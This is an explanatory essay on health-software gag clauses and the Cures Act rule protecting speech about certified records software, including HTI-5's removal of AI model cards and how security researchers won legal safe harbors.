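An emergency doctor orders a panel of 11 laboratory tests. The laboratory sends each result as soon as it is ready, and ten come back normal. The screen shows those ten but has no empty box or "pending" label for the eleventh. The busy doctor does not count the results and sends the patient home. The eleventh result then comes back abnormal, and the hospital has to find the patient, whose condition may be getting worse.

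Suppose the hospital finds that the display misled the doctor. It can warn its own staff and ask the vendor to add a placeholder for missing results. But under the kind of contract that Koppel and Kreda described, it cannot send a warning and a screenshot to another hospital that uses the same software. Unless the vendor fixes the fault or warns its other customers, the second hospital may learn about it only when the same thing happens to one of its patients.

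Ratwani did not trace this fault from one hospital to another, so the last step is an inference. But he said that such problems could occur across many hospitals and products, and that vendors did not hear about all of them. Fear of liability sometimes kept hospitals from reporting problems, and vendors could be reluctant to disclose the ones they knew of.

Buyers generally have to customise these products, as the Institute of Medicine committee noted, so the second hospital might also have set up its software differently and never have the fault. A warning would still be useful, because the second hospital could check its own screens and the first could learn whether its settings were to blame.

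### What the studies of harm measured

Ratwani was the senior author of the largest of these studies, Howe and colleagues' *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm* (2018). The researchers searched 1.735 million safety reports that clinicians had filed in Pennsylvania and at a health system elsewhere in the region between 2013 and 2016. They found 557 reports (0.03%) that named one of the five largest vendors or its product and explicitly suggested that poor usability had contributed to possible harm. The patient suffered temporary harm in 80 of these cases and may have suffered permanent harm in seven, and two patients may have died as a result, according to WBUR.

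Data entry problems accounted for 27% of the 557 reports and alert problems for 22%, according to ECRI's *EHR Usability May Contribute to Patient Harm; Further Research Warranted*. In one report, similar to the earlier example of the missing allergy, the record listed a patient's drug allergy but the software failed to show an alert about it, according to MedStar Health's *MedStar Research Team Links Electronic Health Record (EHR) Usability Issues* (2018). In another case, a doctor entered drug orders for a patient recovering from surgery and left the hospital. The orders looked complete, but the software had never activated them.

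The 0.03% figure is a share of safety reports, so it does not measure the risk to someone entering a hospital. It is probably too low, since clinicians do not report every incident and the researchers left out reports that did not name a major vendor. But a clinician who blames the software may be wrong about the cause. Ratwani also stressed that electronic records had reduced medication errors overall, and the study did not compare them with paper records.

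Studies that looked only at medication found usability problems much more often. *Exploring the Use of Persuasive System Design Principles*, a review of research on incident reporting, describes two of them. Ratwani and colleagues examined 9,000 safety reports about children, filed at three healthcare institutions between 2012 and 2017, and attributed more than a third of the medication errors to usability. Adams and colleagues read 2,700 reports and found 1,508 medication errors associated with information technology. About half of those errors harmed the patient, and 97% involved usability.

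Safety reports cannot show how often clinicians make mistakes with a particular screen, so for *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records*, Ratwani, Savage and colleagues watched emergency doctors do the same simulated tasks at four health systems, two using Epic and two using Cerner. Between 12 and 15 doctors took part at each site. The error rate for prescribing a drug in gradually falling doses ranged from 16.7% to 50%. Some tasks took, on average, eight times as many clicks at one site as at another. The researchers concluded that the way a hospital set up its software mattered as well as the vendor's design, which suggests that hospitals could learn a lot from seeing each other's screens.

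These studies show harm from poor design, but none measures the extra harm caused by silence. To measure that, researchers could find errors that one hospital already knew about and count the patients later hurt by the same errors elsewhere, or compare hospitals that had gag clauses with similar hospitals that did not.

The gag clauses made it harder to study the risk from health software. The Institute of Medicine committee found little published evidence on the size of that risk, and it counted nondisclosure terms among the reasons. It also blamed a lack of agreed measures and of any central place to collect reports, without which even hospitals that were free to speak would have had nowhere to send a warning that other hospitals would see.

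### The vendors' defence and the critics' reply

According to Becker's Hospital Review, vendors said that the restrictions covered only breaches of their intellectual property and that they rarely invoked them. Vendors had a legitimate interest, because a rival could learn from detailed screenshots of a product. AMIA accepted that vendors' concerns about intellectual property and liability might be valid, but argued that patient safety should come first.

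Gary Sastow, a lawyer in New York State, offered another explanation to Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals. He believed the clauses dated from a time when many doctors opposed computerised records and vendors feared their products would get the blame. By 2015 doctors had largely accepted the technology, and he thought the clauses were no longer appropriate.

There is some evidence that vendors restricted more than misuse. Khairat and colleagues recount that one vendor's chief executive refused a well-known researcher's request to include screenshots in a student's master's thesis. The usual purpose of a thesis is research, though it can also reveal a design to competitors.

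The clauses could also suppress reports without a lawsuit. Sastow knew of no case against a hospital for breaking one, but he said vendors could enforce them and might do so at any time. He advised hospitals to have the clause removed or, failing that, to negotiate an exception for weaknesses that were already public. Such an exception helps only after somebody else has risked disclosing the weakness. Another lawyer, Douglas Vaughn, said the clauses could keep hospitals from warning others about software that mixed up patients' records, which had led to patients receiving the wrong treatment. If hospitals stayed silent because of legal warnings like these, vendors had nobody to sue, so the lack of known lawsuits does not show that the clauses were harmless.

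Sastow pointed out that a gag clause should not prevent criticism inside a hospital, but he worried that doctors and nurses would be unsure what it prohibited and would stop raising problems even with colleagues. Users had a similar fear that sharing screenshots might breach a nondisclosure clause and lead to litigation, according to the National Academies' *A Shared Responsibility for Improving Health IT Safety*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine report.

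Khairat and colleagues surveyed people who manage or study health information systems to measure the effect on publication. Of the 126 whose answers they used, 63% said they could not publish screenshots of their hospital's records system with research results, and only 21% said they could do so freely. The researchers had approached about 3,000 people, so the few who replied may have been those with the strongest complaints. About half of the respondents whose institutions used open-source software or had built their own also reported restrictions, which suggests that some hospitals were cautious even without a vendor's contract.

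### How the case for a ban grew

Koppel and Kreda wanted medical associations to reject blanket hold-harmless clauses, and they wanted the organisations that inspect hospitals to have more power over contract terms. They also urged health professionals to lobby Congress. They did not want vendors to pay when someone misused the software or when nobody could have known the relevant medical facts in advance.

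AMIA then set up a task force that included Koppel and employees of GE Healthcare and Siemens, which both sold health software. The task force's paper, *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors* (Goodman, Berner and colleagues), called hold-harmless clauses unethical, according to CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011). Vendors could not easily dismiss the paper as a complaint from unhappy customers, because people from the industry had helped write it.

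The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency responsible for electronic records, had asked the Institute of Medicine for the report to get advice on making the software safer. The committee concluded that barriers to sharing evidence, including these contract terms, posed "unacceptable risks to safety". It recommended that the health secretary ensure "insofar as possible" that vendors let users share safety information, including screenshots. The contracts Politico obtained show that gag clauses were still in use four years later.

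By then, Congress was interested in health records for a different reason. Senators wanted to know why many hospitals still could not send a patient's record to another hospital after $30 billion of public spending. Some vendors charged high fees for the connection or made it technically difficult. At the hearing in July 2015, the cardiologist Michael Mirro, speaking for the 49,000-member American College of Cardiology, asked Congress to forbid gag clauses (*Testimony of Michael J. Mirro*, 2015). The college argued in an attached letter that removing them would help the government document problems with moving data between systems.

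Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked the four witnesses whether they could see "a single reason" for gag clauses. Paul Black, the chief executive of the vendor Allscripts, replied, "I cannot." Whitehouse recorded the panel's answer as "four noes". That September, Politico published its findings from vendor contracts, including Allscripts's, and Becker's Hospital Review named the company in its headline about gag clauses. Allscripts customers had signed such clauses, but Black's answer made it harder for the industry to argue that it needed them.

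Alexander planned to put the results of the hearings into a bill on medical innovation. In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which banned gag clauses for certified software. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, kept pressing the issue. It funded the study of simulated tasks at four health systems, and people from the AMA helped write a November 2018 JAMA article that called gag clauses "a market failure". ONC had still not defined what counted as blocking information about usability and safety, according to MedStar Health's *Improving Electronic Health Record Usability and Safety Requires Transparency*.

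## How did the United States ban those clauses, and did the ban work?

The United States banned gag clauses in health-record contracts by making free discussion of the software a condition of federal certification. Most hospitals need certified software to avoid losing Medicare money, so vendors have a strong reason to comply. The ban gives hospitals and doctors a clear right to describe faults in certified software, but there is little sign that they have published more as a result. Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic health record "gag clauses" and the prevalence of screenshots*, found that the share of relevant journal articles with a screenshot was about 7.5% both before and after the ban. Their sample was small, and they did not measure other kinds of warning, such as calls between hospitals. The ban does not cover uncertified AI products.

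### From the Cures Act to an enforceable rule

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, lists six subjects that vendors must let people discuss. Congress left the details to ONC, which runs the certification programme.

ONC published its rule in May 2020, and vendors had to comply from 30 June. But the agency chose not to act on violations until 5 April 2021, according to *The Communications Condition of Certification*, ONC's guide for hospitals, researchers and patients. It delayed enforcement because of the COVID-19 pandemic. ONC was therefore not ready to punish a vendor for a gag clause until more than four years after the Act.

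### Speech about software and the movement of patient data

The Communications Condition (45 CFR 170.403) protects speech about certified software. People often confuse it with another Cures Act rule, the ban on information blocking (45 CFR part 171), which protects the flow of patients' data.

A vendor that threatens to sue a doctor for publishing a screenshot of a confusing order form may have broken the Communications Condition, but it has not delayed any patient's data. If the same vendor makes it needlessly hard to send a patient's record to another hospital, that may be information blocking, even if everyone is free to complain about it.

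Information blocking is a practice likely to interfere with accessing, exchanging or using electronic health information. The rules against it apply to developers of certified software, networks that exchange records, and healthcare providers, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting privacy or preventing harm to a patient. The Communications Condition binds only developers, so it does not stop a hospital from forbidding its own doctors to publish screenshots.

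| | Communications Condition | Information-blocking rules |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Speech about certified software | Access to patients' electronic data, and its exchange and use |
| Who must obey | Developers of certified software | Those developers, record-sharing networks and healthcare providers |
| Typical violation | Enforcing a gag clause against a hospital | Refusing to send a record without a valid reason |
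| Main penalty | An order to correct the problem, then loss of certification | Fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers and networks; lower Medicare payments for providers |

The two rules overlap. A developer may not stop anyone from telling a government agency about information blocking. Certified developers also promise not to block information, so they can lose their certification for that too, according to a headline in Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*. A vendor that cut off a hospital's data connection to punish it for a critical article could break both rules, by restricting the hospital's speech and interfering with patients' records.

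The Communications Condition carries no fine of its own, and neither rule expressly gives a hospital the right to sue its vendor. A hospital that wants the government to act on a gag clause has to complain to ONC and wait for it to respond.

### What people may discuss

eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, the government's online copy of the regulation, forbids a developer to "prohibit or restrict any communication" about the protected subjects. They are:

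- the software's usability
- its interoperability, or how well it exchanges data with other systems
- its security
- users' experiences with it
- the developer's business practices for exchanging health information
- the way a customer has used it

These subjects cover most of the faults that hospitals once had to keep quiet about. For example, a hospital can now warn others about a screen that doesn't indicate when a test result is pending, and show them what it looks like.

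The protection also covers researchers and patients, and it applies to every medium. ONC gives the example of a blog post about a usability problem. The condition applies to a developer's conduct as well as its contracts, so a developer could violate it by threatening a critic even if the contract had no gag clause.

### Reports to the authorities

Some reports have what ONC calls "unqualified protection", which means a developer cannot restrict them at all. People may include confidential or proprietary information in these reports. They can:

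- make any disclosure that the law requires
- report injuries, hazards and other unsafe conditions to government agencies, the bodies that accredit hospitals, and patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse reports of medical errors
- report cybersecurity threats and incidents to government agencies
- report information blocking and other unlawful practices to government agencies
- tell ONC, or a body that certifies software for it, that a developer has broken the programme's rules

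This is broader than most protections for AI company employees, because a person reporting an unsafe condition does not have to suspect that anyone has broken the law. It also sets no minimum number of deaths, unlike California's rule on catastrophic risks.

The main weakness is that a report to an agency may never reach other hospitals. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health policy, describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Officials did not announce the demands, which became public after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. The pilot shows that an agency can know about faults in an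 AI system for months without warning anyone else, although it did not involve gag clauses.

### Limits that vendors may still impose

A developer can restrict some communications to everyone else, including journalists and other hospitals. It can tell its employees and contractors not to discuss the software publicly, although they keep the right to make the protected reports to authorities. The employee who knows most about a fault may therefore be less free to discuss it than a customer.

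Developers can also restrict discussion of parts of the software that users do not see, such as its source code. In an AI product, those parts would probably include the training data and any hidden instructions to the model. Users can see the answers on the screen, so a hospital could publish a faulty answer without revealing how the model produced it.

Another exception covers what people learn only by helping to test a product before its release. If a hospital tests an unfinished version and finds that allergies are missing, the developer can require the hospital to keep this from the public. Once the product is on the market, the developer can no longer use the exception to stop people from discussing the protected subjects. This rule may be hard to apply to AI, because developers often release a new version of a model while customers are still using the old one.

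A developer may protect its intellectual property, but only with restrictions that are no broader than necessary. It may not forbid fair use, which in US copyright law lets people use part of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism and research. Whether a use is fair depends on the circumstances, so a cautious hospital may still want a lawyer's advice before it publishes an image.

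ONC explains that a developer may limit people to the screenshots they need to show the problem. Under the regulation, the developer may also forbid changes other than resizing and annotation. It can limit video to problems that a still image cannot show, such as a warning that disappears too quickly to read. None of these provisions appears to let a vendor require approval of every screenshot before publication, as one Midwestern medical centre's vendor did before the ban.

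### What happens to old contracts

Developers may not put a prohibited clause in a new contract or enforce one in an old contract. They can leave the clause in an old contract until they next renew or change that contract, but they must remove it then.

Until then, the developer has to tell the customer every year that it will not enforce the clause. These notices began in 2021. Developers don't have to renegotiate thousands of contracts at once, but an unenforceable clause can stay in a hospital's contract for years. A doctor who reads the contract but has not seen the notice could easily conclude that publishing a screenshot is still forbidden.

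### Enforcement so far

A person who thinks a vendor is restricting their speech can tell ONC. If ONC decides to investigate, it sends the vendor a notice and asks for an explanation. A vendor that has broken the rule must then propose a plan to correct the violation. If it fails to do so, ONC can suspend or withdraw the product's certification and bar the vendor from certifying other products.

Losing certification would be a severe punishment for a large vendor, because nearly all US hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*. It would also hurt the vendor's customers, who might have to replace their software or apply for an exemption from Medicare penalties. ONC therefore has good reason to settle for a corrected contract, and vendors probably know this.

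ONC does not appear to have withdrawn any product's certification over a gag clause. The threat may have been enough to make vendors change their contracts, or few hospitals may have complained, or ONC may have resolved complaints without publicity. A new sample of contracts like the 11 that Politico obtained in 2015 would help show whether the clauses have disappeared.

There is more public information about information blocking. ONC publishes a running count of complaints in *Information Blocking Claims*. *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that federal regulators were handling thousands of these complaints by October 2026, though each is only an allegation. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports that in July ONC found fewer record-sharing networks reporting the practice,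 although some companies could still be doing it frequently. These reports concern patients' data, so they cannot show whether customers feel freer to criticise their software.

A vendor that lies about its compliance could also have to pay a large sum under the False Claims Act. Developers have had to confirm twice a year that they meet the conditions of certification, and if a false statement leads the government to pay out money, prosecutors may be able to recover it. In 2017 the vendor eClinicalWorks and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle allegations that included obtaining certification dishonestly. The case concerned the software's capabilities, not gag clauses, but it shows that certification can create financial risk for a vendor even where the condition itself carries no fine.

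### The screenshot study

Raj Ratwani, whose research had linked poor usability to patient harm, worked with Monika Bapna and Kristen Miller to find out whether the ban had changed what researchers published. They counted screenshots, which other researchers may need in order to repeat a study.

They searched Medline, a database of biomedical literature, for US articles published between 1 January 2015 and 30 April 2023. Their search terms combined computerised medical records with usability, patient safety or user interfaces. Bapna and Ratwani independently checked whether each article was relevant and whether it included a screenshot of a design or technical problem. If it had no screenshot, they judged whether it described a problem in enough detail that a screenshot would have helped.

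| | 2015 to 2019 | 2020 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles found | 151 | 70 |
| Relevant to usability and safety | 79 | 40 |
| Included a screenshot | 6 (7.6%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Had no screenshot but would have benefited from one | 8 (10.1%) | 8 (20%) |

The share of articles with screenshots is low partly because most of the articles did not need one. Assuming that every article with a screenshot needed it, six of the 14 earlier articles that needed one included it, compared with three of the 11 later ones. On this measure, researchers became slightly less likely to show the problem after the ban, but the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

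The sample is also too small to rule out an improvement. One more article with a screenshot would have raised the later share from 7.5% to 10%. Even if the ban had doubled the underlying rate to about 15%, a sample of 40 articles would contain three or fewer with screenshots about one time in eight.

Another problem is that the study puts all of 2020 in the later of its two periods, although the rule did not apply until the end of June and ONC did not enforce it until the following April. About 15 of the 40 months in the later period therefore came before enforcement. Bapna and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have submitted some of the later articles while gag clauses were still in effect.

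The study still suggests that a ban may not produce more public evidence on its own. If the change had led large numbers of researchers to publish screenshots, even this small sample would probably have shown it. The number of relevant articles fell from about 16 a year to about 12, though many things other than contracts affect how much researchers write.

### Why screenshots may have stayed rare

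The result may partly reflect the delay between planning a study and publishing it. A study published in 2021 might have begun in 2019, when researchers had good reason to plan without screenshots. The published figures do not separate 2020 from 2023, so they cannot show whether the use of screenshots was starting to rise. A count of articles published since April 2023 would be a simple way to check.

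Researchers may also not know about the rule, because vendors send the notices to their customers, and a letter to a hospital's legal department may never reach a doctor who is writing an article. Bapna and colleagues suggest that ONC's wording could also confuse authors and publishers. But their study did not ask any authors what they knew.

Hospital policy is another possible cause. The survey by Khairat and colleagues found restrictions on screenshots even at some institutions that had built their own software. The Communications Condition does not remove a hospital's own rules.

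A hospital may also want to stay on good terms with its vendor. Bapna and colleagues point out that hospitals often depend on vendors for fixes and upgrades, and that vendors might retaliate. A lawsuit would give ONC clear evidence of retaliation, but a hospital would find it much harder to prove why a vendor took longer to fix its next problem.

Some of the caution may come from journals. An editor who is unsure about copyright may ask the author to get the vendor's permission for a screenshot, which lets the vendor refuse even when publishing it would be fair use. Bapna and colleagues suggest that editors could instead ask for screenshots when an article would benefit from them. Researchers could test how much publishing habits matter by looking at articles about software that hospitals built themselves. If those articles have just as few screenshots, vendors are unlikely to be the main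 reason screenshots are rare.

The available evidence does not show which of these causes matters most. It would help to ask the people who wrote the eight later articles without a useful screenshot why they did not include one. Better information would help any who did not know about the rule, but any who feared their vendor would need ONC to show that it will act.

### The missing allergy in certified software

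A hypothetical example of two hospitals that find the same fault in AI summaries shows why certification matters. At one, the summary tool is part of the certified health-record software. Staff there check 1,000 summaries and find that 40 omit a patient's drug allergy.

The hospital can send all its evidence, including documents the vendor has marked confidential, to a government agency or a patient safety organisation. It must still obey patient privacy law. It can also tell other hospitals that the tool missed the allergy in 40 of 1,000 summaries, because this concerns users' experience of the software. A clause requiring the hospital to keep that figure secret would be unenforceable.

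The hospital could publish a few screenshots to show the fault, using an invented patient to avoid exposing anyone's medical history. The vendor could still restrict discussion of the model's hidden instructions and stop its own staff from publishing internal test results. The rule also does not require the vendor to fix the fault or warn its other customers, who may not learn of it unless the hospital reports it publicly.

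The vendor might argue that the summary tool is not certified. Certification applies to particular functions, and a vendor can add an AI feature that no certification test covers. ONC's guide limits the Communications Condition to certified software but does not explain how the condition applies to an uncertified feature inside a certified product. The hospital could reply that its doctors saw the summary on the certified system's screen and are describing their experience of that system. That seems reasonable, though the hospital would be safer if ONC confirmed it.

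### The missing allergy in a separate product

The other hospital buys its summary tool from an AI company that sells no certified software. The tool makes the same 40 mistakes, but the Communications Condition does not apply, even if doctors copy the summaries into a certified record.

What the hospital can say now depends mostly on its contract. Under terms like those in SpaceXSI's enterprise contract, it might need the company's permission to share the error rate, and it could not rely on the Communications Condition even to report the danger to a regulator. Some contracts may let the hospital say more, but it would have to negotiate for those terms or hope the company had offered them.

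The health-record vendor still could not stop the hospital from describing how the vendor's software displays the faulty summary. The hospital could report, for example, that the display hid a warning about possible errors. But this protection would not cover everything the hospital knows about the AI company's tool.

The information-blocking rules would not fill the gap, because they would generally bind the AI company only if it also sold certified software or ran a network for sharing records. Even then, they would not cover a count of missing allergies, which is information about a product rather than a patient's health record.

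A health-record vendor could also sell the summary tool as a separate, uncertified product. The information-blocking rules would still apply to the vendor, because they cover companies that develop certified software, so patients' data could still be legally protected from the vendor's interference. But the Communications Condition would not protect a hospital's warning about the tool, because the condition covers only certified products.

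### How HTI-5 changes certification

In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed cutting the requirements that software must meet to earn certification. The proposal, known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, revised seven and left 19 unchanged, according to ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register two days later. The rule removes 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39 unchanged (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*).

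The final version keeps several safeguards that HHS had planned to drop. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed for removal criteria on security, quality management and "safety-enhanced design", which requires developers to test certain functions with users. Pennic reports that ONC kept the basic requirements on privacy, security, usability and quality management. The usability requirements matter to hospitals because poor usability contributed to many of the medication errors that researchers found in safety reports.

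ONC's HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), does not change the Communications Condition. It amends five other conditions, including those on real-world testing and developers' statements of compliance. ONC could have rewritten the exceptions to the protection for speech, but it could not have abolished the protection by itself, because Congress put the six subjects in the Cures Act.

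The smaller programme might still change who is protected. If a specialised product was certified only for functions that ONC has dropped, its customers could lose their right to speak freely when the certification ends. This is unlikely to affect the main hospital systems, which still need certification for other functions. ONC also expects the lighter rules to help new developers enter the market for certified software, which would extend the protection to more customers.

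HHS had also proposed changes to the information-blocking rules. One would have clarified that "access" and "use" of health information include automated access and use by autonomous AI systems. That change would have helped AI products get patients' data without protecting anyone who reported a fault in those products.

ONC postponed these changes. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health-record vendors, welcomed the decision and said the agency had taken its concerns seriously. The existing information-blocking rules remain in force.

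### The end of AI model cards

HTI-5 affects AI most directly by removing the requirement for "model cards", which describe how a predictive tool works and how well it performs. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied, according to Nonalgorithmic. These tools include alerts for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and scores for the risk that a patient will return to hospital. The card had to state who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, how the developer had tested it, and its known risks. HTI-5 also removes a related duty to manage the tools' risks.

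ONC's reasons included its findings that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save about $108 million a year indefinitely, which has a present value of $1.55 billion. That estimate covers much more than model cards.

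Most public comments on the issue opposed the change. Some pointed out that the card's main readers were the hospital committees that choose AI tools and check their safety, so it mattered less whether a busy doctor opened it. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

A model card contains the developer's own account of a tool, and the developer may not know about a fault or may describe it too favourably. A flaw report from a customer such as a hospital shows what happened when doctors used the tool. The card can make that report more informative. If a developer stated that its sepsis alert caught 80% of cases and a hospital found that it caught 50%, the hospital could publish both figures and ask the developer to explain the difference.

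A model card is less certain to have helped with the missing allergies. The requirement covered tools that make predictions or similar judgments to support a decision, and a developer might have argued that a summary does neither. After 28 December, this distinction will matter less, because a hospital that wants the developer's test results for either kind of tool will have to ask for them in its purchase contract.

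## How did security researchers win protection from lawsuits?

Security researchers got much of their protection from companies, which began promising in writing not to sue people who looked for flaws responsibly. Governments later made similar promises for their own systems, and a few countries have changed their criminal law. Early court cases helped less, because they usually ended in a settlement or an informal assurance that other researchers could not rely on.

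### Three early disputes

In 2001 Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, and his colleagues planned to publish a paper on defects in a system to prevent music copying. The recording industry threatened them under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the law that contains section 1201, and they withdrew the paper from a conference. The researchers and USENIX, an association that publishes such research, then sued to establish that they had a constitutional right to discuss their work.

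The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA, 2001) wrote to the judge in June that it would not sue over the papers, and the judge dismissed the case in November. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the team decided not to appeal because the industry and the government had given assurances, though Felten would have preferred "an enforceable court ruling". The team could publish, but other researchers who were threatened later had no judgment from the case to cite.

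Michael Lynn fared worse in July 2005. He had found a way to run his own programs on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Under pressure from Cisco, his employer withdrew his talk at the Black Hat security conference, and the organisers let Cisco's staff tear the ten-page presentation out of the printed proceedings. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. Cisco and his former employer went to court, and a day later he agreed to a permanent injunction. The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005) reports that he had to hand over his materials and could not repeat the talk, although he could still do lawful research on Cisco products. His lawyer, Jennifer Granick, said it was hard for an unemployed man to fight such a rich company.

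Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) objected to how Lynn had published the flaw, not to his finding it. It also accused him of using illegally obtained information, and said Cisco had offered a version of the talk that described the flaw without the code. Cisco's concern was reasonable, because attackers could have used that code. But Cisco also argued in the negotiations that its licence banned reverse engineering, as many AI companies' terms now do. Marc Maiffret of the security company eEye predicted that researchers would stop reporting flaws to Cisco.

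In the third dispute, in August 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned a conference talk on weaknesses in the Boston transit system's fare cards. They met with the transit agency and agreed to give it a summary, but would not hand over their slides. The agency sued them under the CFAA, the main US anti-hacking law. The day before the talk, a judge ordered the students not to share information that would help people attack the fare system.

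Ten days later another judge lifted the order and refused the agency's request for a five-month ban. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), he thought the CFAA's ban on "transmission" of harmful code probably did not cover a talk about security. He also doubted that the agency had shown the $5,000 of losses the law requires. By then the conference was over, so the students could no longer give their talk there. The order had also failed to keep the flaw secret, because the agency's own court filings contained enough detail to repeat the attack, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2008). By December the agency was working with the students to improve its security.

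### Which steps came first

Companies began paying for flaw reports long before governments protected the people who made them. After about 2015 each side borrowed from the other.

| Year | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Netscape offers payment for flaws in its web browser | Company |
| 2010 | Google starts paying for flaws in its websites | Company |
| 2015 | First broad copyright exemption for security research | US government |
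| 2016 | Defense Department runs a bounty and publishes a disclosure policy | US government |
| 2018 | The disclose.io project offers standard legal wording | Researchers and companies |
| 2020 | Federal agencies receive an order to publish disclosure policies | US government |
| 2021 | *Van Buren* narrows the CFAA | US Supreme Court |
| 2022 | Justice Department tells prosecutors to spare good-faith research | US government |
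| 2022 | HackerOne launches its standard safe-harbor clause | Company |
| 2023 | Belgium's protection for researchers takes effect | Belgian parliament |
| 2026 | Portugal's protection takes effect | Portuguese government |

The government's template for the 2020 order drew on the Defense Department's policy and on wording from a working group that NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, brought together in 2016. HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for other organisations, then wrote its clause partly in response to Justice Department guidance.

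### How companies' incentives changed

In 2005, a software company could think it cheaper to threaten a researcher than to fix a flaw quickly, because customers did not know about the flaw and a court order might keep them from finding out.

The deadline in coordinated disclosure makes this strategy less attractive, because the details may become public before the company has a fix ready. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, guidance from a centre that coordinates flaw reports, gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range. It recommends treating the deadline as a starting point for negotiation, since some flaws take longer to fix and early publication can help attackers.

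Some evidence suggests that deadlines work. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. It reported in 2022 that companies had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it sent them under this deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 in roughly three years. However, a company may respond faster to Google than to a student, and it can't easily frighten Google with a lawsuit.

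A bug bounty is a payment for a valid report of a flaw. It gives researchers a reason to report the flaw to the company instead of selling it to someone who would exploit it. The company pays only for valid reports, so a bounty can be a cheap way to test its products. Bounties also give the company more reason to avoid legal threats, because if it sues one researcher it may stop getting reports from the rest, as Maiffret warned Cisco.

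Without a published disclosure policy, a researcher may not know where to send a report, and a company may mistake an unexpected email about a security hole for the start of an extortion attempt. In a 2016 survey by the NTIA working group, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw.

Companies have their own legal reason to authorise research. HackerOne points out that some privacy laws treat authorised and unauthorised access differently. If a researcher sees customer data during a permitted test, the company may have a better argument that no reportable data breach occurred.

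### What a standard safe-harbor clause contains

A good example is *Safe Harbor*, a short clause from disclose.io that any organisation can copy into its disclosure policy. It states that research under the policy is authorised under anti-hacking law. This permission gives researchers a defence under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), so it protects them more than a promise not to sue would. The organisation also agrees not to start or support legal action over accidental violations made in good faith.

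The clause also covers anti-circumvention laws, because a researcher with permission to enter a system could still be sued for breaking a lock on the software inside it. The company treats the research as authorised under those laws too, and gives up any claim for getting around its technical controls.

A company's terms of service may forbid the tests that its disclosure policy invites, so the company separately waives those terms, but only where they would interfere with security research. For example, a researcher could use an automated tool to look for flaws even if the terms ban such tools, but could not use the same tool to copy the company's product for a competitor.

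The company also promises that if someone else sues a researcher, it will make it known that the researcher followed the policy, which could be useful evidence of good faith. It does not offer to pay for a lawyer. GitHub, which hosts software projects, states in its own clause that it cannot defend or indemnify researchers against other parties.

In return, the researcher has to meet conditions. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote for federal bodies, has a typical set. Researchers must:

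- report a flaw as soon as possible and allow a reasonable time for a fix before publishing
- avoid invading privacy, disrupting services or damaging data
- exploit the flaw only as far as necessary to confirm that it exists
- stop and report at once if they come across sensitive data

The template also excludes attacks that overload a system and attempts to trick staff, such as phishing. Someone who reads one exposed patient record, stops and reports it would probably meet these conditions, but someone who downloads 10,000 records to prove the flaw exists would not.

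A researcher's protection can depend on who decides whether they acted in good faith. GitHub reserves the "sole right" to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. HackerOne argues that no organisation should make that judgment alone, or withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. If the two sides cannot agree, HackerOne tells them to look to best practices but names nobody to settle the dispute, so a researcher might still need a court to decide.

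These clauses protect testing better than they protect publishing the results. The waiver of the terms of service weakens a company's grounds for closing a researcher's account, but none of the clauses from disclose.io, HackerOne and GitHub expressly promises to keep the account open. The clauses also give no general right to publish, and the company usually sets its publication rules elsewhere in the policy.

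HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* covers only research on a "security flaw or vulnerability". Like the copyright exemption, it would probably not protect someone who counted missing allergies. HackerOne now has a separate clause for AI research.

### What the clause cannot do

A company can give up only its own legal claims, and a single website may depend on several companies. For example, an online shop that lets a researcher test its site may rent its servers from one firm and use another firm's payment system, and neither firm has agreed to the test. Under CISA's template, agencies should get a supplier's authorisation before inviting anyone to test the supplier's system, and leave the system out if they cannot.

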